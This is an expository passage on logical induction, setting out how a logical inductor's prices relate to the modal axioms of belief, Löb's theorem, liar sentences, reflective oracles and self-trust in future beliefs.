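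Let Γ be Peano arithmetic. Alice becomes certain only of what Peano arithmetic proves, so an axiom can be true of her limiting certainty without her ever becoming certain of it. The table shows whether each axiom is true of her limiting certainty and whether she becomes certain of the axiom itself.

| Axiom | Is it true? | Does Peano arithmetic prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| K | yes | yes |
| D | yes, because Peano arithmetic is consistent | no |
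| T | yes, because everything Peano arithmetic proves is true | only if it proves X |
| 4 | yes | yes |
| 5 | only if Peano arithmetic proves X | only if Peano arithmetic proves X |

Axiom 4 holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation, and Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any such calculation. So if Peano arithmetic proves X, it also proves that it proves X.

Axiom 5 fails for every sentence that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove. If Alice became certain that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove some sentence X, Peano arithmetic would prove that it doesn't prove X. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, Peano arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. So Alice never becomes certain that she will never be certain of a particular sentence. She has perfect positive introspection in the limit but no negative introspection.

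The entry for T comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves X, then X", it already proves X. The argument is short:

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves X, then X is true.
2. Add ¬X as a new axiom. The extended theory proves that Peano arithmetic does not prove X.
3. This amounts to proving that the extended theory is consistent, because a contradiction from ¬X would be a proof of X.
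4. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So ¬X contradicts Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves X.

This means that Alice becomes certain of "if I become certain of X, then X is true" only when she also becomes certain of X. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners modest. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that K, necessitation and Löb's principle yield every modal law that Peano arithmetic can prove about its own provability. They therefore also yield every such law that Alice becomes certain of.

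A logical inductor can come close to the missing certainties when the claims concern proofs or searches of bounded length. Its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a value strictly between zero and a dollar. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, its price on day n for "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to a dollar. A similar result replaces axiom 5. If Peano arithmetic doesn't prove X, a program that searches for a proof of X never stops. *Logical Induction* proves that the inductor's price on day n for "the search will succeed within f(n) steps" then tends to zero, though the inductor never becomes certain that no proof exists.

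Given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, Alice's price on day n for "the nth theory is consistent" tends to zero, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found by then. A reasoner who trusted every theory until somebody refuted it would also come to expect no short contradictions, but would go on trusting these inconsistent theories until somebody found the contradictions.

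### Beliefs about today's prices

Introspection works better for today's prices. Because a program computes them, arithmetic can express "Alice's price for X on day n is at least 0.85", and that sentence has a price of its own. For one particular sentence on one particular day, she may get it wrong. Let X₁, X₂, X₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence, though, and let Bₙ be the sentence "Alice's price for Xₙ on day n is at least 0.85". Choose a margin for each day, such as 1/n. The self-knowledge theorem, which *Logical Induction* states for prices between two bounds, then gives the following:

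- If the price of Xₙ on day n is above 0.85 by more than the margin, the price of Bₙ that day is close to 1.
- If it is below 0.85 by more than the margin, the price of Bₙ is close to 0.

The errors tend to 0 as n grows. The first result is an approximate version of axiom 4, since when Alice believes Xₙ, she also believes that she believes it. The second is an approximate version of axiom 5, since when she doesn't believe Xₙ, she assigns Bₙ a probability near 0 and so believes that she doesn't believe Xₙ.

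Suppose Alice kept breaking the first rule, for instance by pricing Xₙ at 92 cents and Bₙ at 60. A trader can respond to the 92-cent price by buying a share of Bₙ. The deductive process will eventually finish computing Alice's prices for day n and confirm Bₙ, so the trader makes 40 cents. By repeating this trade while holding only one unconfirmed share at a time, the trader exploits her. The margin is necessary because a trader's orders have to vary continuously with prices.

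Alice has both positive and negative introspection about today's prices because a finite calculation determines them. By contrast, showing that a sentence has no proof would require ruling out infinitely many possible proofs.

Her beliefs about her own beliefs also don't go out of date as she reasons, because each one is about a numbered day. If her price for q is 40 cents on day 5, then "my price for q on day 5 is below 0.85" is still true on day 6. Such beliefs can go out of date in Bjerring and Skipper's logic. Step logic deals with time in much the same way as the logical inductor, by numbering its moments.

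*Logical Induction* lists introspection among the traditional requirements for a good reasoner but leaves open whether it belongs there. People may know things without knowing that they know them, and it isn't clear how many layers of knowing about knowing anyone should have.

### Belief as an operator and belief as a predicate

A logical inductor can price sentences about its own prices, which brings a danger that modal logics avoid. The ordinary language of modal logic cannot express the sentence "Alice does not believe this sentence", a relative of the liar paradox. The operator □ turns a sentence X into a longer sentence □X that contains X, and no sentence can contain itself as a smaller part.

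Arithmetic has no such protection. Logicians number its sentences, so "Alice believes" can be a predicate B that is true of the numbers of the sentences she believes. Gödel's diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence L for which arithmetic proves

L ↔ ¬B(L).

Suppose B satisfies necessitation and the axioms of KD45, the common logic of belief.

1. Suppose Alice believes L. By axiom 4, she believes B(L). By necessitation she also believes the theorem L ↔ ¬B(L), so K makes her believe ¬B(L). D forbids her to believe both, so she does not believe L.
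2. By axiom 5, she then believes ¬B(L). By the same theorem and K, she believes L, which contradicts step 1.

So a logic that is consistent with □ becomes inconsistent with B. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that for knowledge, T and necessitation alone are enough to produce a contradiction. By T, B(L) implies L, which implies ¬B(L), so ¬B(L) is a theorem. Since L is equivalent to ¬B(L), L is also a theorem, and necessitation gives B(L), which contradicts ¬B(L).

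Dropping T, which belief shouldn't satisfy anyway, is not enough to keep an agent's beliefs consistent if she still believes that she is accurate. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that an agent believes every sentence if she believes the axioms of arithmetic and all logical truths, satisfies K and 4, and believes of every sentence "if I believe it, it is true". This follows from Löb's argument, with belief in place of provability.

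These results don't rule out provability, because it violates axiom 5, and Peano arithmetic doesn't prove D for any sentence and proves T only for its own theorems. Belief at a threshold of 0.85 is also a predicate of arithmetical sentences, so it must violate at least one of their assumptions too.

### A price for the liar

The price version of the liar sentence is "Alice's price for this sentence on day n is below p", where p is a fixed number between 0 and 1. *Logical Induction* proves that her price on day n for the nth sentence tends to p as n grows.

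Let p be 0.8. If Alice priced the sentence at 70 cents, it would be true, and a trader who bought a share would make 30 cents. If she priced it at 90 cents, it would be false, and a trader who sold a share would keep the 90 cents. She can't go on making either mistake, so her price approaches 80 cents.

The sentence is still true at 79.99 cents, and a trader would like to buy as much of it as at 70. But suppose the trader buys one share at 79 cents or less and sells one at 81 or more, with its orders changing linearly in between. At 79.99 cents it buys only a hundredth of a share and makes about a fifth of a cent. Another trader may react more sharply, but its precision on a given day is always limited, and Alice's price can be closer to 80 cents than that limit.

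The logical inductor's price ends up sometimes just below 80 cents and sometimes at or just above it, and traders can't tell which. 80 cents is a fair price in the sense that the proportion of true sentences among the first n comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again as n grows.

Axiom 4 fails. Let p be 0.85, so that the nth sentence, Lₙ, means "Alice does not believe this sentence on day n". Infinitely many of these sentences are false, because otherwise the proportion of true ones would tend to 100%. So on infinitely many days Alice's price for Lₙ is at least 85 cents, which means she believes it. Γ proves that exactly one of Lₙ and "Alice believes Lₙ on day n" is true, so on late days the two prices add up to about a dollar. Her price for "Alice believes Lₙ on day n" is then only about 15 cents. She believes Lₙ but does not believe that she believes it, which violates axiom 4. This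 is consistent with the self-knowledge theorem because her price for Lₙ is inside the margin around the threshold.

Garrabrant and colleagues contrast logical induction with epistemic logic. They cite several logics of how non-omniscient agents change their beliefs, all with explicit operators for knowledge or belief, including the one by Balbiani and colleagues. Logical induction instead uses ordinary first-order logic and refers to its own prices through the recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own code. They say it avoids the paradoxes of self-reference because its beliefs are probabilistic.

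Using probabilities is not quite enough to avoid the liar paradox. Suppose Alice had coherent credences and was always certain of exactly what they were. If her credence in the liar were below p, she would be certain that it was below p, so she would be certain of the liar and her credence would be 1. If her credence were p or more, she would be certain that the liar was false and her credence would be 0. Both cases are contradictory. A logical inductor avoids this contradiction because its knowledge of its own prices is also slightly imprecise.

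*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) relies on a similar imprecision. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program, which may consult the oracle, will output 1 with a probability above p. It may answer at random only when the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about its own output, with p set to one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed.

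*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related exception. It argues that an AI trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior would, in the ideal limit, be right about statements such as "the posterior probability of X is below b", except when that probability is exactly b. Those statements are about the ideal posterior. The AI's own released predictions, however, can affect what they predict, and the paper allows that they may have no self-consistent value.

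### Trusting later prices

Alice can also have expectations about her future prices. On day n, her expected value for a quantity q between 0 and 1 is the average of her prices for the n sentences "q is above 0", "q is above 1/n" and so on up to "q is above (n − 1)/n". If on day 4 the four sentences cost $1, $1, 50 cents and nothing, her expected value for q is 0.625.

Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as 2n or 2ⁿ, that can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). Under the theorem called no expected net update, for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the difference between Alice's price for the nth sentence on day n and the price she expects that day for day f(n) tends to 0 as n grows. If she kept expecting the later price to be 10 cents higher, a trader could buy on day n and sell on day f(n).

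Ordinary Bayesians satisfy an exact version of this for new observations. If a detective will find out tomorrow whether a piece of evidence exists, her credence today in Miss Scarlet's guilt is the average of her credences under the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Alice may instead learn the result of a computation. If she expects to have computed a remote digit by day f(n), her price of 10 cents for "it is a 7" is the average of the two possible prices on that day, a dollar with 10% probability and zero with 90% probability.

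An agent could satisfy this condition without trusting her later self at all. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in X and is sure that she will later compute whether X is true, then adopt a credence of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Her expected later credence is 0.5, the same as her current credence, yet she is certain that her later opinion will be wrong.

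Self-trust should rule this out. It would be too strong to require that Alice's current probability for X be at least p on the supposition that her later price for X will be above p. Another liar sentence, "Alice's price for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5", is a counterexample. On the supposition that the later price will be above 0.5, the sentence is false, so she should give it a probability of 0. Exact information about the later price lets her do better than her later self, who cannot tell which side of 0.5 the price is on.

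The self-trust theorem therefore blurs the supposition. It gives each possible later price a weight, which is 0 up to p, 1 from p + δ upward and rises in a straight line in between, where δ is a small positive number. Write w for the weight of the actual later price, and let v be w if X is true and 0 if X is false. According to the theorem, in the limit,

expected value of v ≥ p × expected value of w.

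When the expected value of w is not close to 0, we can divide by it. Then Alice's probability for X, averaged over the later prices in proportion to their weights, is at least about p.

The liar no longer causes trouble. Its later price will be extremely close to 0.5. If p is 0.49 and δ is 0.005, every price near 0.5 has a weight of 1, so Alice can't infer from the supposition which side of 0.5 the price will be on. Her probability for the sentence stays at about 0.5, which is more than 0.49. If p is 0.5, only later prices above 0.5 have any weight, and they are so close to 0.5 that their weights are tiny. Both sides of the inequality are then close to 0, so it holds, but she learns nothing about the sentence from it.

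The blur makes little difference for an ordinary sentence, such as a claim about a remote digit. Alice may think now that X is unlikely, but if she supposes that she will later price it above 95 cents, she gives it a probability of at least about 0.95. If this kind of trust had to be certain, Löb's theorem would make it useless, because she could have it only for sentences she was going to be certain of anyway. Like the other theorems about sequences, this one holds only in the limit.
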